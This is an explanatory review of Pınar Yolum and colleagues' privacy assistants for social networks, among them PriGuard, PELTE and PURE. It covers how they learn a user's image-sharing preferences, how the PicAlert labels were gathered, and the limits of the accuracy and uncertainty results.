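# Pınar Yolum's privacy assistants that learn what a user wants to share

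## Why a privacy assistant has to learn its user's preferences

A privacy assistant is software that acts for one user and recommends, makes or checks decisions about sharing that user's information. Suppose a father is about to post a holiday photo on Instagram with his baby daughter in the foreground. An assistant on his phone examines the photo before it goes out, compares it with what he has shared and withheld so far, and warns him that he normally keeps pictures of the child within the family. He can take the advice or override the assistant. Pınar Yolum, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, has been designing assistants of this kind with her students for more than a decade. She moved to the Netherlands in 2018, after roughly 15 years at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. (A separate effort, the Personalized Privacy Assistant Project, applies a similar idea to phone apps and internet-connected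 devices.)

### Two senses of privacy

In *Assisting humans in privacy management*, Kurtan and Yolum (2021) distinguish two privacy worries on social networks. The first is surveillance, where the platform's owner, or a firm that gets hold of its data, uses people's posts to profile them and to target advertising or political messages. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, which used the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising without their consent. The second worry is social, where a post reaches people in the network whom its author never meant to reach, such as a manager or a former partner. Yolum's assistants address the social worry, but they don't stop a platform from mining the photos it already stores.

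To limit surveillance, Kurtan and Yolum set a "personal data" requirement that an assistant may learn only from the posts its user has shared and the posts others have shared with her. The platform's store of everybody's posts and settings would supply plenty of data, but a central program with access to all those posts could put them to other uses. Users would then be protected from one another but more exposed to the platform. PELTE, their assistant for predicting who may see an image, follows the requirement. As a result, each assistant has very little data to learn from.

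### Why users need help

People could in principle manage the social side of privacy themselves, using the settings that platforms provide. Facebook lets a user set a general rule for all her images and then change it for individual ones. The general rule is quick to set, but it exposes some images too widely and restricts others unnecessarily. Setting each image separately avoids this but is slow. If the platform also distinguishes relationship types, such as family, friend or colleague, every image needs a privacy setting that permits or denies access for each type.

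People make mistakes with their privacy settings fairly often. In *PRIGUARD*, Kökciyan and Yolum (2016) surveyed 330 Facebook users in Turkey, and 47% reported having shared something with incorrect settings. The figure is only a rough guide, because they distributed the survey on Facebook and 78% of the respondents were women.

A privacy assistant has to learn its user's preferences because nobody can fix them in advance. If tedium were the only problem, a better settings page would be enough. Yolum (2024) gives several reasons why preferences can't be fixed in advance in *Daring to Trust AI*, her inaugural lecture at Utrecht. One person happily shares what another finds private. The same person may change her mind later, or hide from outsiders what she would show to friends. And people, especially newcomers to a network, often do not know what is private for them until they face the choice.

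In the privacy paradox, people who express strong concern about their privacy disclose more than that concern would suggest. There are at least two possible explanations. People may overstate their concern when asked, in which case their behaviour is the better guide to their preferences. Or they may mean what they say but make mistakes when posting, in which case an assistant that copies their behaviour will copy the mistakes too. Yolum proposes learning from what people actually share, but also hopes that assistants will narrow the gap between preference and behaviour. These aims can conflict, because an assistant trained only on a habitual over-sharer's past posts cannot identify the ones he regrets.

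### From written rules to learned ones

Yolum's earlier assistants relied on users to state their preferences. In PriGuard, which Kökciyan and Yolum built, a user specifies which groups of people may and may not see each type of post. The assistant rewrites these rules as commitments, which are conditional promises from the network to the user. Say Dennis wants his friends to see his pictures but not his location. The network then promises that if X is a friend of Dennis and P is a picture post about Dennis, X can see P. It also promises that if X is a friend of Dennis and P reveals where Dennis is, X cannot see P. A violation is any case where the "if" part holds and the "then" part fails, and the software can search for violations much as one queries a database.

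The search also uses general rules about what viewers can infer. A post with a geotagged picture reveals a location, and two people tagged in one picture were in the same place. These rules matter because other people can cause a leak, and the leaked fact may not appear in the post. Alice, who wants nobody else to see her pictures, may choose the wrong audience herself, or Charlie may post a concert picture and tag her in it. Dennis may reveal his location through a geotag he has forgotten about. A leak can also take two posts. If Dennis shares a picture with Charlie tagged in it and Charlie separately announces where he is, their contact Eve can work out where Dennis is, even though neither post alone breaks Dennis's privacy rule.

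Kökciyan and Yolum proved that the search is sound and complete, meaning that it reports only real violations and misses none if it runs over the whole network. The proof assumes that the software has a correct description of the network and of the users' rules. The search was also reasonably fast. On a Google+ network of 65,328 users, a full check took about 26 seconds, and a check limited to one user's direct contacts took about 19 milliseconds.

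Kökciyan and Yolum assume that PriGuard's users already have their privacy policies in place, and remark that a method for recommending policies would be useful. PriGuard cannot help a user who is unable to say what she finds private, and if she states a rule badly, it enforces the rule as stated. Some rules are also much harder to apply than to write. Software can check "no pictures of babies" by looking for a baby, but "no pictures that reveal my location" is harder to check because a landmark, the other people in the picture, or (in Yolum's example) some combination of local flowers and tiles may give the place away. PriGuard has no image processing of its own, so it can reason only about tags, geotags and other information already attached to a post.

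Kepez and Yolum (2016), in *Learning Privacy Rules Cooperatively in Online Social Networks*, start with a user who has written no rules. Alice is visiting New York and wants to surprise two friends who live there, Bob and Carol. She excludes them from the audience of several posts but forgets to do so at the Statue of Liberty, which ruins the surprise. An assistant that had learned from her earlier exclusions could have caught the mistake. Their assistant records each post as a training example containing its type, time, location and tagged friends, the identity of one contact, and whether Alice let that contact see it. A standard classifier learns from these examples to suggest whom to exclude next time. Alice makes the final decision.

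With 50 or more training posts, the classifier was right every time. Its accuracy fell to 86% with 25 posts, about 81% with 13 and 64% with seven. Part of the drop came from small training sets in which every example happened to have the same answer, so the classifier learned to give only that answer. The perfect score deserves some caution because Alice and her contacts were simulated. The content came from Flickr and Reuters, but the correct answers came from invented rules such as "hide posts from the USA from Bob and Carol". It is much easier to learn a simple rule applied consistently than to learn a real person's preferences. Kepez and Yolum tried to allow for this by flipping some of the decisions at random, to imitate people who act against their own wishes. With one decision in ten flipped, the best classifier stayed above 90% and most of the others fell below 85%. With more flipped,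 none did well.

The lowest scores in the range reflect the cold start problem, in which an assistant has little to learn from because its user has shared little. In Kepez and Yolum's approach, Alice's assistant sends the post to other users' assistants and asks each for a verdict. It doesn't ask for their users' rules, because those are private too. It then follows the majority verdict, weighted by trust. An assistant gains a point of trust each time its verdict on one of Alice's earlier posts matches hers. The advisers in the trial included one with exactly Alice's preferences, two with different preferences, one that answered at random, one that always allowed and one that always refused. Kepez and Yolum reported only preliminary results, in which a few interactions were enough to identify the trustworthy advisers.

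To get advice on a post, Alice's assistant has to describe it to others before she has decided who may know about it, a problem that also came up in the discussion of surveillance. Kurtan and Yolum list this method among those that violate their personal data requirement. They also object that it relies on a fixed set of features and still needs either a large training set or trusted advisers. Kepez and Yolum left inference for later work, so their assistant could learn that Alice hides her location but not that some other detail in a post would reveal it.

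### PicAlert and what its labels mean

Testing an assistant that learns requires images that people have already labelled as private or public. For PELTE, PURE (an assistant that hands uncertain decisions back to its user) and a later system called PEAK, those labels come from PicAlert, a public set of Flickr images. Zerr, Siersdorfer and Hare (2012) report in *PicAlert!* that they collected 90,000 recent uploads over four months. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022) dates the collection to 2010. Zerr and colleagues then set up an annotation game that showed players five photos at a time. Players had to imagine that they had taken the photos themselves and mark each one private, public or undecidable. Photos counted as private if they had to do with the private sphere, such as self-portraits, family, friends or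 the home, or if they showed objects one would not show the entire world, such as a private email, and all others counted as public.

Eighty-one people aged ten to 59 labelled 37,535 images. Zerr and colleagues accepted a label if at least 75% of an image's judges agreed on it, which gave 4,701 private and 27,405 public images and left the rest undecidable. It is unclear how many judges a typical image had. Aycı and colleagues write that 17% of the images have conflicting labels, while *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor* (2022) reports that 17% have more than one annotation. If the second description is right, most images had only one judge, whose opinion decided the label.

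Later studies using the dataset also handled disagreement between annotators differently. Kurtan and Yolum dropped images with conflicting labels from most of their tests, whereas Aycı and colleagues counted an image as private if even one annotator had labelled it private. Accuracy figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Researchers can use data like these to test whether a method picks up the broad pattern in what people tend to regard as private. Kurtan and Yolum found such a pattern when they ran tagging software over their selection of images. The software attached the tag "people" to 93% of the private images, and the most common tag among the public ones was "no person".

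PicAlert cannot show what any one person wants to share. The annotators did not know who was in the pictures, who would see them or what the photographer had hidden on other occasions. They marked each picture as private or public for the world at large, so the labels do not distinguish between sharing with family and sharing with colleagues. Kurtan and Yolum acknowledge that the labels do not map to real users of a network, so they cannot be used to trace how a person's preferences change over time. The photographers had also already put these pictures on Flickr, including the ones labelled private. The labels record what strangers say they would do with a picture, and the privacy paradox gives reason to doubt stated preferences of that sort.

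*Personalized privacy-aware image classification*, a 2016 study, found that generic privacy models perform badly on images that real people contribute, and that a few examples from the particular user help.

### Counting the mistakes

Three measures recur in the tests. Accuracy is the share of all images that the assistant labels correctly. Private recall is the share of truly private images that it labels private, and public recall is the share of truly public images that it labels public. Take an invented user with 100 images, 20 of them private and 80 public, and two assistants that make different mistakes:

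| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Private images labelled private | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Public images labelled public | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 83% |
| Private recall | 75% | 95% |
| Public recall | 90% | 80% |

Assistant A is more accurate than B, but it would share five private images where B would share one. A program that labelled all 100 images public would be 80% accurate without protecting any private images, and on PicAlert's own mix of accepted labels it would be about 85% accurate. This is why Kurtan and Yolum tested on equal numbers of private and public images, where such a program is only 50% accurate. Private recall alone can also mislead, because labelling every image private would bring it to 100% but make the network useless to someone who joined it to share.

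Most people would probably still choose B. A user who finds that her assistant has wrongly hidden a landscape can publish it the next day and has lost very little. If it has wrongly released a picture of her in hospital, she can delete the post, but people who saw it will remember it and may have kept copies. Kurtan and Yolum cite research by Klemperer and colleagues showing that people worry more about access wrongly allowed than about access wrongly denied, so they report private recall in each of their experiments. How much worse it is to wrongly share a picture than to wrongly hide one depends on the person, and Aycı and colleagues point out that for some users the two mistakes may be equally bad.

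## PELTE: predicting who may see an image from its tags

PELTE recommends a privacy setting for a new image based on what the user did with earlier images that had the same tags. If she has almost always hidden pictures tagged "child" from her colleagues, PELTE is less likely to recommend showing them the next one. The recommendation can replace the network's default setting, and the user can override it. Kurtan and Yolum (2018) outlined the method in *PELTE*, a short abstract without experiments. Their 2021 paper extended it to several relationship types and tested it.

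### The case against one central classifier

Kurtan and Yolum set three requirements besides the one on personal data. The assistant must work with little data, because one person shares few images. It must follow its own user's preferences even when the people around her have different ones. It must also be robust, working on any network without special configuration and handling missing or inconsistent tags.

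Many earlier systems relied on a single classifier and a large collection of images from many people. Kurtan and Yolum object that such a classifier brings back the surveillance problem, needs far more images than one user has, and gives everyone the same answer about the same picture. Its input is a fixed list of features, which its builders must recompute whenever they change the number of tags. In the 2018 abstract, they add that no single party could realistically have access to all the images and settings. This claim seems doubtful for Facebook, but it fits distributed networks such as diaspora*, where people keep their own data.

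There is also a case for central classifiers. In *Image Privacy Prediction Using Deep Neural Networks*, Tonge and Caragea (2019) argue that privacy is not purely subjective, and that a large set of images reveals patterns most people share. They also repeat Zhong and colleagues' objection that personal models need a lot of data from each user and take too much time and storage. PELTE largely avoids the time and storage problem because it stores only counts, in a table with one row per tag, so the table grows with the number of different tags rather than the number of images.

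### From tags to a decision

Software generates the tags. The tests used Clarifai, a commercial service that takes an image and returns up to 20 keywords. An outside service receives the picture before the user has decided who may see it, which is hard to reconcile with the personal data requirement. A tagger built into the network or the assistant would also work.

For each tag, the assistant records an image frequency, the number of images with that tag that its user has shared. It also records a public image frequency for each relationship type, the number of those images that she let people of that type see. If she shares a picture tagged "beach" with only her family, the tag's image frequency and its public image frequency for family both go up by one, while its public image frequencies for friends and colleagues stay the same.

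Kurtan and Yolum adapted PELTE's way of weighting tags from information retrieval. Search engines give weight to a word that is frequent in one document and rare in others. A tag occurs only once in an image, so instead of counting it there, Kurtan and Yolum look at how consistently it appears on private or public images. "Drink" is a good sign of privacy if it appears only on images the user keeps private, while "person" is of little use if it appears equally often on private and public ones.

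When the user uploads a new image, the assistant calculates a score for each relationship type:

score = sum of the tags' public image frequencies ÷ sum of the tags' image frequencies

The score lies between 0 and 1. The assistant adds up the counts before dividing, so a common tag has more influence than a rare one. Kurtan and Yolum chose this because a tag the user has often used gives more precise information about her preferences.

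An image will usually have some tags that are not yet in the table. PELTE gives each of these new tags the average image frequency and average public image frequency of the tags already there. The ratio of those two numbers is the user's overall average, so new tags pull the image's score towards it, and an image with only new tags gets exactly that average as its score. Kurtan and Yolum want this result because an assistant without relevant experience should be cautious.

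The assistant then compares the score with the user's average for that relationship type, which is the sum of all public image frequencies in the table divided by the sum of all image frequencies. It permits access if the score is above the average by more than the margin, denies access if it is below by more than the margin, and is otherwise undecided.

### A worked example

Kurtan and Yolum print part of one user's table, with 23 tags. If those rows were the whole table, the image frequencies would add up to 582 and the public image frequencies to 227 for family, 64 for friends and 45 for colleagues. Suppose the user uploads an image tagged "child", "son" and "vacation", and the margin is 0.01:

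| | Image frequency | Family | Friend | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 28 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| son | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| vacation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 43 | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Score | | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| User's average | | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Recommendation | | permit | deny | permit |

PELTE would let colleagues see this picture, although the user let them see only two of her 28 "child" images, two of 11 "son" images and one of four "vacation" images. She has withheld nearly everything from colleagues, so a score of 0.12 is high for her.

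Kurtan and Yolum defend the comparison with an average by arguing that a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, ignores how open a person generally is. If someone's average is 0.9, a score of 0.7 suggests that she is less willing than usual to share the image. If her average is 0.1, a score of 0.4 may be a reason to share. The comparison is a sensible way to find images that a user is more likely than usual to share, but it is a weaker reason for sharing them, because an image can suit colleagues better than her average one and still be one she would probably withhold. Wrongly allowing access in this way is also more worrying than wrongly denying it.

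The weight of common tags can also matter a lot. The same table contains "bay", "surf" and "shore", each of which the user has used once, on an image open to everyone. An image with only those three tags scores 1.00 for friends. If the tagger adds "people", which the user has on 95 images, 12 of them shown to friends, the score drops to 0.15, just above her average for friends.

### Learning from what friends share

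When a score is undecided, PELTE uses a second table, which counts the images that friends have shared with the user. The idea comes from social learning theory, which holds that people observe others and act like them. Kurtan and Yolum cite Burke and colleagues, who found that newcomers to a social network watch what their friends share and then share similar things. PELTE can use friends' images only if it can see the images' tags and privacy settings. Unlike Kepez and Yolum's assistant, it does not have to describe a new post to others to get advice.

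Friends whose choices resemble the user's have more influence. For each image a friend has shared with the user, the assistant checks whether the friend's choice matches what it would have recommended from the user's own history. The proportion of matches becomes the friend's weight. If eight out of ten match, each of that friend's images adds 0.8 to the counts instead of 1. The assistant leaves out images for which it can't make a clear recommendation from the user's own history, and it calculates a separate weight for each relationship type. For a new user, every friend starts with a weight of 1.

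A single weight per relationship type is rather coarse. If a friend agrees with the user about everything except pictures of children, the friend's high weight will still apply to those pictures. Kurtan and Yolum acknowledged in 2018 that an assistant might trust a friend on some kinds of content and not others, and left this for future work.

The formula also makes PELTE use the friends' table in some clear cases. If a user has never let colleagues see anything, her score and her average are both 0 for every new image, so the difference is always within the margin. PELTE will then follow her friends' habits even though her own are perfectly consistent.

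PELTE never prompts the user for a decision on an undecided image. Aycı and colleagues later objected that it does not explicitly measure its uncertainty or account for how serious each kind of mistake would be for the user, and they designed PURE to do both.

### Results on simulated users

Kurtan and Yolum tested PELTE on a simulated network of 59 users and 146 friendships, with a structure taken from real Facebook data. They used about 7,000 PicAlert images, half labeled private and half public, each with 20 Clarifai tags. The simulation assigned the images to users at random and used the PicAlert labels in place of the users' own decisions. After training, each assistant labeled 20 new images. Kurtan and Yolum ran every experiment 20 times and averaged the results.

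Without the friends' table, accuracy rose from about 70% with four images per user to 85% with about 25, and private recall rose to around 95%. Since half of the images were public, public recall must have been about 75%, so PELTE would have hidden roughly a quarter of the public images.

It is unclear how much of this required detailed learning about privacy. Nearly all the private images had the tag "people", while 72% of the public ones had "no person". A rule that labels an image public if it has the tag "no person", and private otherwise, would be about 83% accurate, assuming the tagger never gives an image both tags. Kurtan and Yolum argue that simple rules are not enough, because some private images have no people in them and many public ones do. But an assistant could get close to 85% accuracy by learning from its 25 images that pictures of people tend to be private. Research on other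 image sets also suggests that the main pattern is simple. *Human-interpretable and deep features for image privacy classification* (2023) reports that whether an image contains people matters much more for its privacy label than how many it contains. In *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities*, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) matched the performance of much larger models by training only 732 parameters on top of an existing scene recogniser.

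Kurtan and Yolum describe PELTE's accuracy as on a par with that of central classifiers, which scored between 83% and 87% on PicAlert. The comparison is only rough because the test sets differed. Tonge and Caragea used three public images for every private one, so labelling every image public would have been 75% accurate. Their most accurate model, at 88%, found 66% of the private images and 94% of the public ones, which would make it about 80% accurate on an equal mix. Kurtan and Yolum's test, however, was easier in that it had no disputed images. It's unclear from these results which approach is better, but PELTE reached the same range of accuracy with a tiny fraction of the data.

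The friends' table helped most when users had few images. With three images per user, it raised accuracy from under 70% to nearly 80%. Kurtan and Yolum concluded that an assistant no longer needs the table once its user has shared about ten images. A margin of 0.01 was enough to get the benefit. With a margin of 0.1, PELTE kept using the table even when the user had plenty of images of her own, and accuracy hardly improved.

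These gains are probably larger than real users would see. A simulated user had five friends on average, so with three images each, the friends' table held about 15 more examples. Those came from the same random pool of images, with labels from the same annotators, so they were as informative as the user's own. Real friends differ in what they photograph and what they consider private.

To simulate such differences, Kurtan and Yolum reversed the public and private labels on all of some users' images. They raised the margin to 0.1 so that more decisions would depend on friends, and measured accuracy only on those decisions, for the users whose labels they had not reversed. Accuracy fell as the number of reversed users grew, but much more slowly when PELTE weighted friends by similarity. With 30 of the 59 users reversed, accuracy was 30% higher with the weights than without them.

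This shows that the weighting works against friends whose choices are the exact opposite of the user's, and these friends are the easiest to detect. If an assistant's own estimates are right 85% of the time, they will match such a friend's choices only about 15% of the time, so her images will get little weight. Friends who disagree with the user on one sensitive subject would be harder to filter out, and the simulation included none.

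### Fewer tags, worse tags and disputed labels

PELTE still worked well with fewer tags. With 20 training images per user, its accuracy was over 81% with five tags per image and close to 70% with only one. In *The impact of abstract and object tags on image privacy classification*, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2025) later studied how the number of Clarifai tags affected centrally trained classifiers on three other image sets. More tags helped on all three, with five extra tags adding as much as five percentage points. In the set with the most subjective labels, abstract tags did about four points better than names of objects when an image had five tags or fewer, but the difference disappeared above ten tags.

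The source of the tags made a bigger difference for PELTE. When Kurtan and Yolum replaced Clarifai's tags with ones written by Flickr users, accuracy dropped to 65%. Users wrote fewer tags, about nine per image, and many of these appeared nowhere else in the collection, so PELTE had no past uses of them to count. Combining both kinds of tags brought accuracy back to almost 85%, so the users' tags did little harm as long as Clarifai's more consistent tags were also included.

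Kurtan and Yolum also put back the images with conflicting labels. Accuracy fell only slightly when they added images on which a majority of annotators agreed. It fell to 80% when they also added images on which annotators were evenly split and counted them as private. They consider this a small loss, which seems fair, and it is debatable whether calling an evenly split image public is a mistake.

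### Individual taste and relationship types

The main weakness of the evidence is that the simulated users had no preferences of their own. The simulation assigned images to users at random, so their collections differed only by chance. The 85% therefore measures how quickly an assistant can learn the annotators' common view from a small sample. Kurtan and Yolum say they had no suitable data. An ideal test would need real members of a network, connected by several relationship types, and a label for each type on every image.

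They had to test PELTE with one relationship type for the same reason. In their view this does not threaten the method's validity, because PELTE treats each type independently. It does so when calculating on the user's own table, but the test still left out situations that several types would create. Half of the test images were public and all had the same number of tags, so users' averages were around 0.5. Comparing a score with the average was therefore nearly the same as using the fixed cut-off that Kurtan and Yolum reject. The test provides little evidence about cases like the colleagues in the worked example, where the average is 0.08.

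The friends' table may also work less well with several types. In the simulation, friends' assistants received both private and public images, which makes sense if "private" means "friends only". But if a user can hide a picture from her friends, it never reaches their assistants, so their tables would contain very few examples of what people withhold from friends.

*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a test with real individual preferences, in which ten people wore camera glasses in daily life and marked the parts of their own recordings that they wanted to hide. The EgoVeil system went through each person's clips in order, starting with no record of that person's choices. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on the parts to hide and the parts to keep, was 57% without the user's earlier choices and 96% with all of them. This supports Kurtan and Yolum's view that an assistant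 should learn from its own user, although the sample is small and the decisions were about what to mask in a video, not which contacts may see it. EgoVeil also uses a language model fine-tuned on other people's decisions, which PELTE's personal data requirement would rule out.

The participants' explanations are less encouraging for a method based on tags. Three wanted to hide the shipping labels on parcels and two did not mind showing unopened parcels, a difference PELTE could in principle learn. But participants left a computer screen visible when it was blank and hid it when it showed emails or a private conversation. PELTE could learn that distinction only if the tagging software gave the two screens different tags.

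## PURE: handing uncertain decisions back to the user

PURE examines the image itself instead of its tags, so it could in principle learn to tell a blank computer screen from one full of emails. It starts from a model trained on thousands of images labelled by strangers, so a new user gets recommendations from her first upload. For each image, PURE predicts a privacy label and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. If the uncertainty is above a threshold the user has set, PURE recommends nothing and leaves the decision to her. PELTE's margin also identifies unclear cases, but PELTE then checks friends' images and never asks the user.

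Unlike PELTE, PURE doesn't distinguish between types of relationship. It labels pictures only as private or public, so it can't recommend showing a picture to friends but not to colleagues. Aycı and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Evidence for private and for public

An ordinary classifier turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to one. If it gives a photo a 50% chance of being private, half of the similar photos in its training data may have been private, or the training data may have contained nothing like it. Murat Şensoy, one of PURE's designers, introduced evidential deep learning with two colleagues in 2018 to distinguish these cases. The network outputs two positive numbers, the evidence for private and the evidence for public, which are supposed to work like counts of supporting examples.

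Aycı and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, and replaced its last layer with one that has two outputs. An exponential function makes both outputs positive. Adding one to each gives two parameters:

α = evidence for private + 1

β = evidence for public + 1

These define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible value of the probability "this image is private" is. With no evidence, α and β are both 1 and the curve is flat. As evidence accumulates, the curve narrows to a peak. Four quantities follow:

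belief that the image is private = (α − 1) ÷ (α + β)

disbelief = (β − 1) ÷ (α + β)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (α + β)

expected probability of private = α ÷ (α + β)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. Here are three invented images, with the uncertainty threshold at 0.7:

| | Evidence for private only | Hardly any evidence | Much evidence on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 9 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.3 | 20 and 20 |
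| Belief | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.475 |
| Disbelief | 0 | 0.11 | 0.475 |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Expected probability of private | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| PURE's response | recommends private | delegates | recommends a label |

For the image with much evidence on both sides, PURE has only a 50% chance of being right, yet it will not delegate the decision to the user. Its uncertainty is only 0.05 because the formula counts missing evidence but not conflicting evidence.

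The training procedure partly makes up for this. It scores the network on how close its predictions are to the true labels, and adds a penalty for evidence that supports the wrong label. Suppose the training set contains many similar kitchen photos, half labelled private and half public. Evidence for either label would be penalized on half of these photos, so the network can avoid the penalty only by producing little evidence for either.

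With squared error as the measure of closeness, the penalty at α = β = 20 is about 2.05, while the extra evidence improves the rest of the score by only about 0.15. With the penalty at full strength, the best values for the kitchen photos are α = β ≈ 1.1, which gives an uncertainty of 0.89. Aycı and colleagues also give a logarithmic version of the score, for which the best uncertainty is about 0.75. PURE would delegate these photos under either version.

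This works only if the network recognises a new kitchen photo as one of the disputed kind. The formulas also allow it to produce a lot of evidence on both sides for an unfamiliar image. The labels omit some of the conflict, because an image on which annotators disagreed is labelled simply as private in the training set. High uncertainty can now mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that people disagree about images like it. More training data might help with unfamiliar images, but only the user can settle the disputed ones.

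Wang and Zhang avoid the problem in EgoVeil by comparing the system's score for masking part of a video with its score for keeping it. EgoVeil asks the user when the two scores are close, so evenly balanced evidence always leads to a question.

### What delegation achieves

Aycı and colleagues trained PURE on 27,000 PicAlert images and tested it on 5,000. They call this a balanced subset, and the results fit a roughly equal mix of private and public images. The source of so many private images is unclear. Zerr and colleagues accepted only 4,701 private labels, and counting every disputed image as private would probably not bring the total to 16,000, half of the images used. If the set contains repeated images, and copies of the same image are in both the training and test data, the test was easier than it looks.

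Without delegation, PURE was 89% accurate. Accuracy on the remaining images rose as PURE delegated more of the most uncertain ones. The numbers of mistakes below follow from the rounded accuracies, so they are approximate:

| Share delegated | Images PURE labels | Accuracy on these | Mistakes on these | Private recall on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 89% | 550 | 87% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 92% | 360 | 89% |
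| 25% | 3,750 | 95% | 190 | 92% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 97% | 75 | 95% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 99% | 13 | 98% |

Delegating 25% of the images gives the user 1,250 decisions and prevents about 360 mistakes. PURE would therefore have been right about roughly 70% of the delegated images, so Aycı and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that these are the images PURE would have got wrong. Going from 25% to 50% gives the user another 1,250 decisions and prevents only about 115 more mistakes. PURE's selection is still much better than chance, since it gets only 11% of all images wrong. EgoVeil's selection was similarly useful. When it asked the user about 5% of its decisions, 40% of those would have been wrong, compared with 16% of decisions picked at random.

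The accuracy figures leave out the images that PURE delegates. If the user decided all 1,250 of these images correctly, she and PURE would together be right about 96% of the time. If she got 29% of them wrong, as PURE would have, delegating them would not improve accuracy. She probably does better than that on her own photos, but these images are likely to be hard, and the survey of Facebook users suggests that mistakes are common. The test had no user, so it doesn't show how much delegation improves accuracy.

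Aycı and colleagues let users set the threshold because users differ in how much they want to be involved. PURE decides everything at a threshold of 1 and leaves everything to the user at 0. At 0.8, it still delegates 31% of the images, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 only raises this to 43%. Someone who wants to decide about one image in ten would need a threshold above 0.8. At 0.7, the setting the paper suggests, she would have to decide about nearly a third of the images, which is a lot for an assistant that is supposed to be unobtrusive.

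### Comparison with other ways of measuring uncertainty

Aycı and colleagues compared PURE with three alternatives built on the same ResNet50 network. The first was a standard classifier. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with some units randomly switched off and averages the predictions. The third, a deep ensemble, averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

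For this comparison, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when private and public are equally likely. Entropy doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, so the image with α = β = 20 has the highest possible entropy. The comparison therefore tests PURE's probabilities, not the evidential uncertainty that PURE uses to decide when to delegate.

At an entropy threshold of 0.4, the results were:

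| | Share of images labelled | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|
| PURE | 48% | 97.8% |
| Standard network | 51% | 95.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 53% | 95.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 88% | 93% |

PURE did better than the standard network and Monte Carlo dropout while labelling a similar share of images. Its lead over the deep ensemble is much less clear, because the ensemble labelled nearly twice as many images. When PURE delegated 10% of images by its own uncertainty measure, it was 92% accurate on the rest, about the same as the ensemble. When both delegated the same share, Aycı and colleagues report that PURE led only if that share was above 70%. PURE needs less computation, though, because it uses one network instead of five.

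### Adapting to the user's costs and labels

Besides the threshold, a user can tell PURE how bad each kind of mistake would be for her. PURE multiplies misleading evidence by the cost of the mistake before it calculates the training penalty. Take a private image for which the network produces one unit of evidence for public. The penalty is 0.19 if the cost of wrongly sharing is 1, and 1.49 if it is 10. The network therefore learns to be more reluctant to produce evidence for public. (One sentence in the paper has private and public the wrong way round, but the formula and the results agree.)

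Aycı and colleagues tested this with a "sensitive" user, for whom wrongly sharing a private image is ten times as bad as wrongly hiding a public one. Private recall rose from 86% to 91%, and public recall fell from 92% to 89%. For 1,000 private and 1,000 public images, PURE would wrongly share 90 instead of 140 and wrongly hide 110 instead of 80. With each wrongly shared image counted ten times, total errors would fall by about a third.

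A simpler method could use the same penalties. If wrongly sharing is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping something private, the assistant minimizes the expected penalty by recommending public only when the probability of private is below 1 in 11. This rule needs no retraining when the user changes her mind about the penalties, but it needs reliable probabilities. Aycı and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

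PURE can also learn from images the user has labelled, but there are too few of these to replace the public training set. When PURE was trained on 2,700 images, its accuracy was 79%. With 270 images, its accuracy was 55% and it identified only 11% of the private images. PURE therefore trains on the public set first and then adjusts the model using the user's own labels.

To test this fine-tuning, Aycı and colleagues picked the three PicAlert annotators who had labelled the most images. They also fine-tuned the model on other people's labels, to check that any benefit did not simply come from more training. These are the shares of images that PURE delegated at a threshold of 0.7:

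| | Before fine-tuning | After, with own labels | After, with others' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 32% | 19% | 34% |
| Annotator 2 | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| Annotator 3 | 34% | 22% | 29% |

The annotators' own labels clearly made a difference. But there were only three annotators, and a typical user would have fewer labels to offer than they did. More importantly, the paper reports how often PURE delegated but not how accurate it was for these people after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a network more confident without making it more accurate, in which case PURE would ask fewer questions and more of its mistakes would go unnoticed.

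### Criticism of the uncertainty estimates

Several researchers have questioned whether evidential deep learning measures uncertainty at all. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reason that if a model is uncertain because it has seen limited data, retraining it on a different sample should change its prediction. They retrained an ordinary network 100 times on fresh samples of artificial data, measured how much its predictions varied, and compared this variation with the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks. The estimates were often far off and depended heavily on the strength of the training penalty. They conclude that the estimates have no quantitative meaning but can still be good enough for ranking cases by uncertainty.

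This matters more for some of PURE's results than for others. Delegating the most uncertain 25% of images requires only a good ranking, and the test shows that PURE's ranking is useful. A fixed threshold of 0.7 requires the uncertainty value itself to be meaningful, and to keep the same meaning when the model changes. The fine-tuning test relies on this. If fine-tuning lowers all the uncertainty values, PURE will delegate less at 0.7 even if it is no better at telling private images from public ones.

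Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained evidential networks on more and more data. Test accuracy rose, but the uncertainty meant to reflect a lack of data hardly changed. They trace this to the training objective, which pulls the network's output towards a target that does not depend on the number of examples. Their proof does not apply exactly to PURE, because it covers methods that penalise all evidence and PURE penalises only misleading evidence. But the kitchen photos show a similar effect. The best uncertainty for them is the same whether the training set contains 20 such photos or 20,000, so PURE's "evidence" isn't really a count of examples.

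Shen and colleagues think these methods mainly detect unfamiliar inputs. They also tested how well different methods find a classifier's mistakes, which PURE needs to do. The best results came from training several networks and then teaching a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This takes more computation during training, but the finished assistant would still need only one network.

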